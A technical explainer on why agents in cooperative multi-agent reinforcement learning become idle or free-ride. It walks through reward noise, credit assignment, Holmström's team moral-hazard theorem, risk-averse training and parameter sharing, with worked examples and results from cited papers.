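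Larger teams lost this advantage. The agents' estimates for different actions moved closer together, as one would expect if the reward held little information about any one agent. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents keep a river clean, policies tended to become more random as teams grew. In a team of four, two agents settled into picking apples and the other two into cleaning separate halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them tended to work on the same stretch. So noise may show up as duplicated or aimless activity, which an engineer would miss by looking only for motionless agents.

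Larger teams often face other difficulties as well. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones trained on a shared reward succeeded far less often as the grid got larger, while drones with individual rewards held up better. The paper attributes this to each drone's contribution becoming unclear as more agents join. But the gap between the two rewards was smaller on maps with many tasks, where drones find rewards more easily, so rare rewards may account for part of the failure on large grids.

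### Rewards the agent did not cause

Spurious rewards do lasting harm when they coincide with one of the agent's actions more often than with another. This can happen because teammates improve during training, while the agent updates only its estimate for the action it just took.

Suppose each episode has one decision, to work or to idle. Early on, the teammate earns 1 point per episode and the agent is too unskilled to add anything, so the agent's estimates for working and idling both settle at 1. By chance the agent mostly idles. The teammate then improves and earns 5 points, and the estimate for idling rises to 5. The estimate for working stays at 1, because the agent has hardly worked since. If working would now add 2 points, its true value is 7. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 7, and it takes 11 tries to overtake 5. If the agent makes a random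 choice in 5% of episodes and half of those choices are to work, it will need about 440 episodes. If the engineer has already turned exploration off, the agent will stay idle permanently.

Partial observation matters here because the agent can't see that its teammate has improved. If it could see the teammate, its network could learn that episodes with a skilled teammate go well whichever action the agent takes. The same accident can also favour working over idling, so which agent ends up idle may vary between runs, and in some runs none may.

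In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019), a learning agent played two-against-two beside a scripted teammate. With a team reward, it learned neither attack nor defence. It learned to defend and pass when its reward covered goals, its own gains and losses of possession, and its teammate's losses of possession. According to the paper, this reward differed from the team reward in that the agent no longer got anything when its teammate won the puck. The result fits the idea of spurious rewards, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could see enough of its teammate to tell where those rewards came from.

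Pina and colleagues' method, Independent Causal Learning, tests for a causal relation between an agent's own observations and the team reward. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise uses causality to penalize lazy agents. An auditor should be careful about treating a missing causal relation as the cause of laziness, because an agent that has been idle for a long time will have few observations related to the reward, whatever first made it idle.

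### When success is too rare to learn from

Some tasks give no reward until the team has nearly finished. Most early episodes then score zero, so idle and useful behaviour get the same estimate. Suppose a door opens only while two agents stand on separate plates, and an untrained agent is on its plate at the right moment in 5% of episodes. The door then opens in one episode out of 400. If it needs three agents on three plates, it opens in one out of 8,000.

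Suppose one agent can also open the door alone, and does so by chance in one episode out of 100. The team will probably discover that route first. Once one agent has learned it, its partner's random moves get in its way, and the partner has the same problem as the weaker footballer. Giving the team more reward at that stage won't necessarily help the partner, because rare rewards are no longer the reason it stays passive.

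Researchers have encountered the basic problem in several environments. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Discrete-Continuous Hybrid Action Spaces* (2019) reports that two attackers who act at random in Half Field Offense almost never score against a goalkeeper, so the researchers added other rewards. *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024) used StarCraft battles in which the team earned a reward only for defeating one or all of its enemies, not for damaging them. Two widely used methods, QMIX and MAPPO, failed to solve these battles.

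A team can fail without containing a lazy agent, since all its members may be putting equal effort into the wrong actions. Liu and colleagues report, however, that lazy agents damage both exploration and the use of what the team has already learned. They also extend their causal definition of a fully lazy agent to whole teams. Their remedy, LAIES, adds a reward for affecting the outside world.

Agents in the Laser Learning Environment can see the whole map, which helps to separate the effects of rare rewards from those of partial observation. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The team gains 1 point for each gem and each agent that reaches the exit. A death costs 1 point and ends the episode. According to *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), both value decomposition and QMIX failed to complete this environment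 in earlier work by Molinghen and colleagues, who blamed the lack of any reward for crossing a laser. The paper points out that they gave no evidence for this. Limited vision can't explain the failure, but the penalty for dying might, since it could discourage agents from going near the lasers at all.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The term "lazy agent" comes from experiments in which Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents on three tasks to compare several ways of learning from a team reward. In Fetch, both players start on the same side of a map, pick up items on the far side and carry them back. The team earns 3 points for a pickup and 5 for a delivery. It does best when the players alternate, with one reaching the pickup point just as the other gets back to base. In Switch, the players start at opposite ends, and each earns 1 point for the team by reaching a goal at the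 other end. If they meet in a corridor, one of them has to back out. Fetch and Switch each had an open map, a map with one corridor and a map with two. Checkers, the task with apples and lemons, was the seventh test.

Because the agents saw so little of the map, their networks included a memory of past observations. The methods compared were independent learners, a centralized controller with a separate value for every pair of actions, and value decomposition. Value decomposition estimated the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, and each agent then acted on its own term. Every method had ten runs of 50,000 episodes on each test, with different starting positions and initial weights.

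Sunehag and colleagues also tried value decomposition with shared weights, role identifiers and channels between the agents' networks, as well as a centralized controller that used a sum.

Every version of value decomposition with separate agents did much better overall than the independent learners and the controller that learned a value for every pair of actions. The controller that added together a value for each agent's action came in between. The gap between the two controllers bears on the paper's two explanations for laziness, partial observation and discouraged exploration, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 survey, repeats as if they were one. Both controllers received both agents' observations, so the gap can't be due to what they saw. They differed in how much they had to learn: with eight actions per agent, the pair controller had to estimate 64 values in each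 situation and the sum controller 16. Partial observation may still have hurt both, because two small windows leave most of the map out of sight.

These comparisons measure the team's reward, which doesn't show how the agents divided the work. In Fetch, for example, a round trip is worth 8 points, so a team that completes 100 trips earns 800 points whether one player makes them all or each makes 50. The paper doesn't report how often each agent was idle or how much it contributed, and it doesn't explain how the lazy agents were identified. The only breakdown by agent is a plot from one game of Fetch, played by a pair with value decomposition and shared weights. Both agents earned points in that game, and each agent's term generally rose before its own pickups and deliveries. The paper has no such plot for the teams it describes as lazy.

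Even the extent of the problem is unclear. In the introduction to their 2017 paper, Sunehag and colleagues write that the centralized controller left one agent lazy in "a simple experiment". In the 2018 conference version, they write that this happened on several tasks. They don't name the tasks in either version.

Value decomposition didn't always prevent laziness either. On the Fetch map with one corridor, the version without shared weights still had a lazy agent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that value decomposition avoids the problems of the other methods. Discouraged exploration would explain this result, since a separate term can make an agent's effect easier to detect but doesn't stop a beginner from blocking the only corridor. With shared weights and role identifiers, the pair learned the task perfectly, perhaps because the beginner could use its partner's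 experience. Sharing weights makes agents interchangeable, which Sunehag and colleagues call agent invariance. This property caused problems in Checkers, where the two players' rewards differ tenfold.

Later work has weakened the case against the methods that lost in 2017. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites two studies in which independent agents trained on the team reward alone matched value decomposition methods on StarCraft tasks. Those agents shared parameters and used PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, whereas the independent learners of 2017 had separate weights and learned values. It also cites agents that learned to divide labour in a hide-and-seek game after training with shared parameters and a team reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement* (2019) reports that both independent learners and centralized learners, which consider joint actions, found cooperative solutions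 in simulated football, with the independent ones converging slightly faster on average. The 2017 results are therefore good evidence about how particular algorithms performed on seven small tests, but they only weakly support the claim that a team reward by itself makes agents lazy.

### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can start by reading the passive agent's value estimates, which takes no new training. If the method learns a policy without a value for each action, the engineer can use the action probabilities as a rougher substitute. These distinguish an agent that almost always idles from one that chooses nearly at random.

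Several causes may produce similar estimates, so the engineer also has to change the training and see what happens. Collecting more episodes before each update is an especially useful test because it averages out the noise from teammates but doesn't make a weak shooter any better than its partner. Having the agent practise alone helps with both problems, so that test wouldn't distinguish them by itself. One cause can also lead to another, as when a rare reward leads to a solo solution, so the engineer should repeat the diagnosis if the agent is still passive after one cause is gone.

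| Symptom | Likely cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent works and the other idles. The idle agent's estimates clearly favour idling, and the team reward falls when the engineer makes it act. | Its practice costs the team. | Collect more episodes per update, then separately let the agent practise alone before it rejoins the team. Only the practice should help. |
| All agents avoid an action that pays only if they take it together. | Each agent's estimate averages over teammates that don't cooperate. | Program the teammates to take the action every time. The remaining agent should learn to join in. |
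| The team earns rewards regularly, but the agent's estimates are nearly equal and its choices look random. The problem grows with the team. | Teammates' rewards act as noise. | Freeze the teammates, turn off their exploration and collect more episodes per update. The estimates should separate. |
| The estimate for idling rises as a teammate outside the agent's view improves. | The agent gets credit for rewards it did not cause. | Add the teammates' observations and actions to the agent's input during training. This should help more than extra episodes do. |
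| The team reward stays near zero, and so do all the estimates. | Rewards are too rare. | Start some episodes close to success, or temporarily reward an intermediate step. The agents should begin to learn. |

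## Choosing the reward: shared, divided, individual or mixed

An agent can also become idle even though its training worked. If its reward includes a penalty for effort, doing little may be its best policy, and more exploration or data won't change that. To check whether a reward has this effect, an engineer has to look for its equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy.

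### Two robots pushing one object

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two robots that push an object towards a target. Their efforts, $a_1$ and $a_2$, add up. If the target is at 12, the shared reward is

$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2-12)^2$$

The highest possible reward is zero, which the robots get when the object lands exactly on the target. If the reward doesn't penalize effort, every pair of efforts that sums to 12 is both optimal and an equilibrium, whether the split is 6 and 6 or 12 and 0. When one robot supplies all 12, any push by the other makes the object overshoot. The idle robot can't improve the result, so it isn't lazy. Which of these pairs training reaches depends on chance.

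Now suppose that each robot also pays a private cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$ and that both receive the full reward $R$. Robot 1 maximizes $R-\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$12-a_1-a_2 = a_1$$

Each robot therefore pushes until its effort equals the remaining distance. The two efforts must be equal, so each is 4 and the object stops at 8.

If the designer instead gives each robot half of $R$, the benefit of pushing halves while the cost stays the same:

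$$\tfrac{1}{2}(12-a_1-a_2) = a_1$$

Each robot now contributes 3, and the object stops at 6.

| Each robot receives | Effort of each | Object stops at | $R$ | Total cost | $R$ minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of $R$, minus its own cost | 4 | 8 | −8 | 16 | −24 |
| Half of $R$, minus its own cost | 3 | 6 | −18 | 9 | −27 |

Stopping at 8 gives −24, the best result any pair of efforts can achieve. Reaching the target has a total cost of 36 if two robots push 6 each, and 72 if one robot does it alone. Copying the full reward to each robot leads to the best outcome because robot 1's effort has no effect on robot 2's cost. Any change in robot 1's effort therefore changes its own score by as much as it changes $R$ minus the total cost.

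For the same reason, the robots would choose the same efforts if the designer subtracted the total effort penalty from each robot's reward. Private and shared penalties can lead to different choices once an agent can influence how much its teammate does. Suppose either of two agents can do a job that carries a penalty of 0.4, and that if one waits, the other will do it. Waiting spares an agent the 0.4 if the penalty is private, but not if it is shared, because then both agents lose 0.4 whoever does the job.

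### Why wages fail where rewards need not

The loss from halving the reward is an example of a theorem that Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* for people who share what they produce together. Border (2004) gives the full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Each of $n$ members chooses an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$, and the efforts together produce an output $x$. Nobody can observe the efforts, so member $i$'s pay $s_i(x)$ can depend only on the output, and the payments must always add up to the output. The theorem is that no such pay rule makes it an equilibrium for members to choose the efficient efforts, which maximize output minus total cost.

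For smooth pay rules, the proof is short. At the efficient efforts, a little more work by any member raises output by exactly as much as it costs that member. A member will choose that effort only if its pay rises by the full extra output, so $s_i'(x)=1$ for every member. But the payments add up to the output, so the slopes must also add up to 1, and both conditions can't hold with two or more members. With the halved robot reward, each slope is ½, so both robots do too little.

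Pay rules with sudden jumps don't help either. When output falls, nobody can tell who held back, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member. With $n$ similar members, the cuts must total about $n$ times the lost output, but if payments must add up to the output, they can fall only by the amount lost.

Holmström's solution is an owner who doesn't have to pay the team the whole output. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. This can restore the efficient efforts, but the bonuses add up to less than the output, so the team has to give up some money.

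A training reward is a number in a program, so it has no budget, and a designer can give the full reward to every agent, which makes every slope 1. The theorem applies only if the designer chooses to divide the reward. The designer could also give a bonus for reaching a threshold, but this creates a second equilibrium. Suppose each robot gets 9 points if the object reaches 8 and nothing otherwise, still minus its private cost. If both push 4, each gets the 9 points minus a private cost of 8, and neither gains by pushing less. If both stand still, neither gains by starting to push, because reaching 8 alone has a private cost of 32. Untrained robots that barely push may never leave this second equilibrium.

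Engineers can divide a reward without meaning to. Many training programs average the members' rewards, which is harmless when agents aren't penalized for their own effort, because multiplying the entire reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. But if the program then subtracts a penalty for each agent's own effort that isn't scaled down with the reward, the penalty grows relative to the reward as the team grows. When ten robots each receive the full reward, each contributes about 1.1, the object reaches 10.9, and the reward minus the total effort penalty is −6.5. When each receives a tenth of the reward, each contributes 0.6, the object stops at 6, and the reward minus the total penalty is −19.8. Dividing the effort penalties by the same number as the reward prevents this.

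### What the team reward should count

Tokens are the obvious effort to charge for in a team of language models. *s$^3$* (2026) charges them to the whole team. If $N$ agents may each generate up to $L$ tokens, every agent receives

$$R = S\left(1-0.25\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{tokens the team used}}{NL}\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Failed attempts carry no token penalty, because otherwise a team that expected to fail could gain by quitting early. Under this rule, no agent can shift its token penalty to a teammate.

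It can still be best for an agent to do nothing. Suppose three agents out of four use their full allowance and succeed on 95% of problems, for an average reward of 0.77. If the fourth agent also uses its full allowance, the average can't exceed 0.75, even if the team then solves every problem. In this case, the fourth agent is silent because the reward penalizes token use. A designer who would rather have the extra accuracy should lower that penalty before trying to make the agent more active.

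The definition of success also affects what a second agent can add. Under the reward in *s$^3$*, another correct answer adds no reward once a teammate has the right one. *s$^3$* rejects averaging over agents because that would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. It also rejects a sum because that would give a larger team a higher reward merely for being larger.

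*COSAC* (2026) trained teams on multiple-choice questions with team rewards based on individual correctness and on agreement. One version of the reward is the share of agents that answer correctly. Another, the consensus reward, is the share that chose the most common answer if that answer is right, and zero otherwise. The two differ only when the most common answer is wrong. If one agent out of five is right and the other four agree on a wrong answer, a second agent that switches to the right answer adds 0.2 to the first reward and nothing to the consensus reward. That should make individual contributions harder to learn under the consensus reward. Consistent with this, the paper's proposed credit-assignment method had its largest lead over other methods under that reward, although the test had only ten questions.

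### Equilibria with one worker

Giving every agent the full team reward leaves two problems. Each agent still learns from a signal that includes the noise in all its teammates' rewards. The shared reward may also allow several equilibria, including some in which the agents divide the work unevenly.

Qu and colleagues illustrate lopsided equilibria with a game in which two agents each choose whether to work. Both receive 1 point if at least one works, but an agent that works loses 0.4. If the partner works, idling earns 1 and working earns 0.6. If the partner idles, working earns 0.6 and idling earns nothing. So there are two equilibria in which one agent works and the other idles. In a third, even equilibrium, each agent works 60% of the time at random.

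The lopsided equilibria, in which one agent works and the other idles, are better for a team that stays together. If we count the reward once and subtract both agents' costs, the team gets 0.6 when one agent works and 0.2 when both do. In the even equilibrium, both agents idle at the same time 16% of the time, and the team gets 0.36 on average. The idle agent in a lopsided equilibrium is a free-rider, but the team would gain nothing if that agent also worked.

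Pairing one worker with one idler is no longer reliable when partners change. If an engineer trains many such pairs separately and then mixes their members at random, a quarter of the new pairs have two idlers and earn nothing, and another quarter have two workers, one of which wastes its effort. Researchers call this test cross-play. It makes free-riding easy to see because a table of results for all pairings shows a checkerboard of good and bad scores.

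### Training for an unreliable partner

Qu and colleagues try to remove the lopsided equilibria by making agents cautious about their partners, which they call strategic risk aversion. Each agent judges its policy against a pessimistic version of the partner. If $x$ is the partner's actual policy and $u$ is the agent's own score, the agent maximizes

$$\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[u] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x)\right\}$$

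The minimum is over other policies $p$ that the partner might follow. $\mathrm{KL}(p,x)$ measures how far $p$ is from the real policy, so the agent prepares for bad behaviour that resembles what the partner does now. A larger $\tau$ allows more pessimism.

Suppose the partner in the game above works 90% of the time. On average, idling earns 0.9 and working earns 0.6. With $\tau=10$, the pessimistic value of idling is

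$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-10}+0.1\right)\approx 0.23$$

Working still has a value of 0.6, because it secures the reward whatever the partner does. The cautious agent therefore works.

The main theorem covers games between two agents with the same roles, a finite set of actions and private costs. It defines the degree of free-riding, $\delta$, as the gap between the two agents' average costs. For each game there is a constant $C$ such that, if $\tau > C/\delta^2$, no equilibrium has a gap larger than $\delta$. To halve the permitted gap, a designer has to quadruple $\tau$. $C$ depends on the reward, the costs and how randomly the agents act, so in practice the designer has to find a suitable $\tau$ by trial. The definition also doesn't suit specialists, since two agents with different jobs may incur very different costs without either free-riding.

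Qu and colleagues describe their results as a "free lunch", because caution can raise the agents' scores as well as protect them. In the robot example, the average effort rises above 4 as $\tau$ grows. Leaving out random variation around the average, each robot's own score is −16 at an effort of 4 and peaks at −14.4 at an effort of 4.8. But adding the two scores counts the shared reward twice. If an operator receives $R$ once and pays for both robots' energy, the extra effort lowers the operator's total from −24 to −25.9. Whether caution leaves the operator worse off therefore depends on how much the shared reward is worth to them.

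Qu and colleagues developed SRPO (Strategically Risk-averse Policy Optimization) to apply the idea to neural networks. Each agent trains with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary learns to lower the agent's score but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner, which is learning at the same time. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, in which each agent trains on its own experience using the policy method PPO, and trained both for the same number of interactions with the environment.

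One test used a simplified kitchen. Both agents received 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for its own movements and 2 for collisions. Training with IPPO always produced one agent that avoided moving while its partner did the work. With SRPO, both agents contributed, the pairs earned more, and the agents' scores hardly changed when they were given new partners. Free-riding disappeared as $\tau$ increased.

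The movement penalty probably doesn't explain the idle cooks by itself. Each agent receives 11 points for a delivered onion, enough to offset the penalty for 55 steps, so an idle agent would have gained by making extra deliveries if it could. The higher scores under SRPO suggest that the pair could have done better. One agent may have learned to keep still because of collisions during practice, for example when a beginner blocked a corridor.

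In another test, two chasers shared 1 point each time one of them caught a runner. SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO with the partner and the runner from training, but much better with new ones. Qu and colleagues describe some of the IPPO chasers as free-riding. However, the stated reward has no individual penalty for effort, so these chasers gained nothing by doing less, and they may have been lazy or unnecessary. SRPO teams were also steadier with new partners in a four-player version of the card game Hanabi.

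In the last test, pairs of small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems. Each model answered alone, then twice revised its answer after reading both answers from the previous round. Qu and colleagues paired models of different sizes that had trained separately, and counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were correct. SRPO beat IPPO in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in five of them and by 13.7 points (84.8% against 71.1%) in the sixth. When the partner was an untrained model from another family, the trained model's own accuracy was 1.6 to 8.4 points higher with SRPO.

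These results support the claim about new partners better than the claim about free-riding. The task as described doesn't penalize either model for effort, and the reported accuracies don't show how much each one contributed. The smaller gains may also be noise. Under IPPO, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84.6% of problems with the 0.5-billion one but only 70.9% with a 3-billion one, so the results seem to depend on much besides the method.

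### Rewarding each agent for its own results

A designer can avoid the noise and free-riding of a common score by giving each agent only the reward it earns itself. This works if the agents' jobs are independent. Otherwise, the agents have no reason to do anything that helps only their teammates.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested this in nine environments where individual and collective interests conflict. In all nine, agents trained on individual rewards earned less than agents trained on a common reward. In Coop Mining, one of the environments, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, or find a partner and mine gold, which gives each miner more. Another, Clean Up, is a version of the river-cleaning game that Radke and colleagues used. Selfish agents can be very busy, so a count of useful activity is more informative than a count of movements. Guo and colleagues record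 such a count for each environment, such as the amount of gold mined or the number of river tiles cleaned.

The reward may also change which job an agent learns. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, an agent rewarded for goals became an attacker when it also received a reward of 0.8 for winning possession and a penalty of 0.8 for losing it. When the penalty also applied each time its teammate lost possession, the agent became a defender.

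If a task has no natural individual score, the designer has to invent one, and agents will learn whatever raises it. Such a score can need a lot of correction, as it did for OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-against-five video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already earned so much reward. A similar penalty reduced the reward for a last hit, the final blow on a minor enemy unit, to about 0.4. Even then, 13 last hits earned a player more than the 5 points for winning the game, before adjustments for game time and the enemy's rewards.

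A language model can also judge the agents. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) used rankings from GPT-4o to train individual rewards for a rescue task. In one episode, an agent earned reward for saving victims and for turning towards the right target. It lost reward at two moments when its teammate made progress while it did "nothing special". The paper presents this as a way to avoid lazy agents, but such rewards could penalize a reserve agent that is right to wait.

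These rewards give some protection against busywork because they are potential-based: the agent receives the change in a score for the current situation. If it walks in a circle and everything returns to its original state, the gains and losses cancel, apart from discounting. But if the judge mistakenly gives a high score when the agent has only changed location, the agent will learn to go there.

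### Mixing individual and team rewards

OpenAI Five combined the two kinds of reward with a weight called team spirit. If agent $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the agent receives

$$r_i = (1-w)\,\rho_i + w\,\bar\rho$$

where $w$ is the team spirit. At 0, each agent keeps only its own reward, and at 1, all five receive the average. OpenAI raised the weight from 0.3 to 1.0 over the course of training. The stated reason was that a low weight early on reduces noise while each agent learns to fight, although the final aim is a weight of 1.

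A made-up example with five apple pickers shows the effect of the weight. An agent that cleans the river loses one apple and brings its teammates three in total. An agent that takes an apple a teammate was about to pick gains one, and the teammate loses one. The last column gives the number of trials per action an agent needs to detect an improvement of 1 apple in its own picking, assuming every agent's apple count varies independently by the same amount.

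| Team spirit | Reward for cleaning | Reward for taking a teammate's apple | Trials per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 40 |

With a team-reward weight of 0.3, learning to pick apples is almost as easy as with an individual reward, but agents have no reason to clean. At 0.8, they benefit from cleaning, and picking is still much easier to learn than with a pure team reward. However, an agent needs about 129 trials to detect the benefit of cleaning at 0.8, compared with 10 at 1. So it makes sense to start with a low weight and raise it once the agents have basic skills. But at any weight below 1, agents still gain some reward by taking a teammate's apple or gaming the individual score.

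OpenAI's second training run, called Rerun, suggests that the last step isn't always necessary. The engineers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 starting on day 13, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level of skill before the planned increase to 1.0. Since Rerun also changed three other settings on a schedule, it doesn't isolate the effect of team spirit. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI removed the detailed rewards for things like gold and kills. The agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though they needed far more practice.

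*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) asks how much of its own reward an agent can keep before cooperation fails. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so $s=1/n$ amounts to a team reward. In one game, agents pay into a pool that multiplies each contribution by $k$ and divides the proceeds equally. After the exchange, each point that an agent contributes changes its reward by

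$$\frac{k}{n}-s$$

The agent therefore contributes only if $s$ is below $k/n$. The paper also considers a pool with a lower multiplier for large contributions. With four agents, if the pool triples contributions up to some level and multiplies anything above it by 1.5, agents contribute up to that level when $s$ is below 0.75, and everything they have when it is below 0.375. Equivalently, team spirit must be above 0.33 for agents to contribute up to that level, and above 0.83 for them to contribute everything. With a moderate weight, all agents may therefore contribute something, but much less than the team needs.

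Guo and colleagues tried several mixtures in their nine environments. They describe each by a ratio, which is what an agent gains when a teammate earns a point divided by what it gains when it earns the point itself. Agents did best in Clean Up at a ratio of ½, which in a team of five corresponds to a team spirit of 0.83. Gift Refinement, in which agents pass each other tokens that grow in value, needed the fully common reward. So a weight that worked in one task is only a starting point for another.

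### Sharing within smaller groups

A designer with many agents can also split them into groups that each share a reward. Suppose each of 12 agents can spend 1 point to create 4, which are divided evenly among all 12. A group of two gets back only 0.67 of a point, so its members won't make the effort. A group of four gets back 1.33, so the effort is worthwhile. Learning is also easier than in a group of twelve, since an agent in a group of four needs only a third as many trials to detect its own effect. The best group is then the smallest one that gets back more than the agent spends. Its members may still harm other groups, for instance by taking their apples.

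Radke and colleagues prove a theorem for each side of this trade-off. The first is that, in some environments, an agent in a larger team is more likely to receive a reward for a useful step that has no direct reward. The second is that the information in an averaged reward shrinks to zero as the team grows, because the average settles near the same value whatever any one agent does.

Small teams did best in their experiments. In Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents must gather both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing, teams of two, three and four did best, and larger teams did worse. In the river-cleaning game, teams of two and four did better than a team of three, in which two agents cleaned and only one picked apples. Sharing reward too widely can also produce too many helpers. In the smallest environment, agents in large teams went too often to the place that makes rewards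 available and too rarely to the place where they could collect them.

These results don't directly show that dividing a large team would help. In the river-cleaning game and the smallest environment, Radke and colleagues added agents to a single team, so the number of agents and the size of the reward-sharing group grew together. They do cite earlier studies in which populations that were not fully cooperative learned more productive policies than fully cooperative ones. An engineer with 12 agents can test whether dividing the team helps by keeping all 12 in the environment, training them in groups of two, three, four, six and twelve, and comparing the total reward of all 12 across group sizes.

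## Choosing how much of the network agents share

Whatever the reward, the designer must also decide whether the agents share weights. If the two footballers shared one network, neither could become the better shooter, because every shot by either player would change the weights they both use. Sharing weights got rid of the lazy agent on the one-corridor Fetch map, but it makes it harder for agents to do different jobs.

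### Why sharing works against idleness

A shared network reduces the harm from noise in teammates' rewards. In the earlier example, an agent in a team of $n$ needed $8n$ trials of each action to detect its own effect. If all the agents have the same job and explore independently, a shared network can pool their trials. The network still needs about $8n$ trials of each action in total, but each agent has to make only about 8.

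The agent invariance that comes with sharing also works against idleness. Sunehag and colleagues define it precisely: a policy $\pi$ is agent invariant if, for every reordering $p$ of the agents,

$$\pi(p(\bar h)) = p(\pi(\bar h))$$

Here $\bar h$ lists each agent's history (what it has observed and done so far), and $\pi$ turns that list into a list of action probabilities, one set per agent. The equation means that if the agents swap histories, they also swap behaviour, so what an agent does may depend on its situation but not on which agent it is. For example, if the policy makes the first agent fetch and the second wait, then after a swap the first waits and the second fetches.

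An invariant policy therefore can't make one particular agent idle in every situation. It can still learn that the agent farther from the ball should wait, and then an agent that always starts farther away will always wait. Varying the starting positions during training prevents this. An invariant policy can also make every agent idle, as in the crate example, but that failure is easier to notice because the team reward stays low.

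### Two tasks, two identical views

Suppose two agents see exactly the same thing and have to divide two tasks between them. Each task earns the team 1 point, however many agents do it. A shared network gives both agents the same probability $\alpha$ of choosing the first task. If they choose independently, the probability that they pick different tasks is

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\le\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The best they can do is choose at random, which completes both tasks half the time and earns 1.5 points on average. Players who meet head-on in a Switch corridor have a similar problem.

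The usual remedy is a role identifier, typically a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the agent's number. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adds an identifier to every observation so that agents with shared weights can develop different roles. In the two-task example, the network can learn to send agent 1 to the first task and agent 2 to the second, which always earns 2 points. Sunehag and colleagues found that identifiers improved performance on Switch.

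If a shared network is also given each agent's role, "Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" (2017) calls it only conditionally agent invariant, because two agents behave alike only if they have the same role. The network can therefore learn that agent 2 should stand still. The paper reports no such case, but the design doesn't prevent it, and language models that share weights but have different prompts could have the same fault.

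Memory can sometimes replace identifiers. If the agents remember their own last choice and can tell whether they clashed, they can choose tasks at random until their choices differ and then keep those tasks. They separate within five rounds 97% of the time. This policy is still agent invariant, and chance decides which agent does which task in each episode.

### What identifiers and separate networks cost

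*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-task problem to $n$ agents and $n$ tasks. If $k$ agents choose the same task, each receives $1/k$, so the average reward equals the share of tasks that at least one agent chooses. The agents receive individual rewards and cannot idle, so this tests how they divide work rather than whether they are lazy. Each episode had ten rounds, and every agent saw all the choices from the previous round. The last column below shows the expected score if every agent chooses uniformly at random, $1-(1-1/n)^n$.

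| Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared with identifiers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The shared network's scores match those agents get when they all choose the same task. Separate networks scored highest, but with 16 agents they did no better than random choice. Adding identifiers raised the shared network's scores, but they were still below random choice at every team size.

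The network with identifiers could represent a perfect division of the tasks, and it came close to one when the agents played single rounds with no earlier choices to observe. Tessera and colleagues attribute its difficulty in the longer game to conflicting updates. When two agents see the same thing but need different actions, an update that helps one tends to undo what the other has learned. When the researchers removed the observations and left only the identifiers, the conflict almost disappeared and the scores rose.

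Identifiers can also hurt performance when agents should behave alike. In a companion game that rewards identical choices, 16 agents scored 1.00 with a plain shared network, 0.55 with identifiers and 0.07 with separate networks. In the StarCraft tests in *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), identifiers improved results for teams of five and eight marines. They didn't help a team of 27 marines or the mixed team on the MMM2 map, and they slowed training.

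Tessera and colleagues' method, HyperMARL, processes each agent's identifier separately from its observations. One network reads the identifier and produces the weights of the agent's policy network, which reads the observations. In a task where four agents have to collect different pieces of food, HyperMARL performed as well as separate networks, while an ordinary shared network did worse even with as many weights as HyperMARL. HyperMARL also did no harm where similar behaviour works best. In a 20-agent battle, its best setting won 45% of games and the best ordinary shared network won 42%, a difference within the margin of error.

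Whether separate networks are worthwhile depends largely on how different the agents' jobs are. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) found that one shared network did better than separate networks in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where agents mostly do similar things. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled a different part of a robot's body, such as the front or hind legs.

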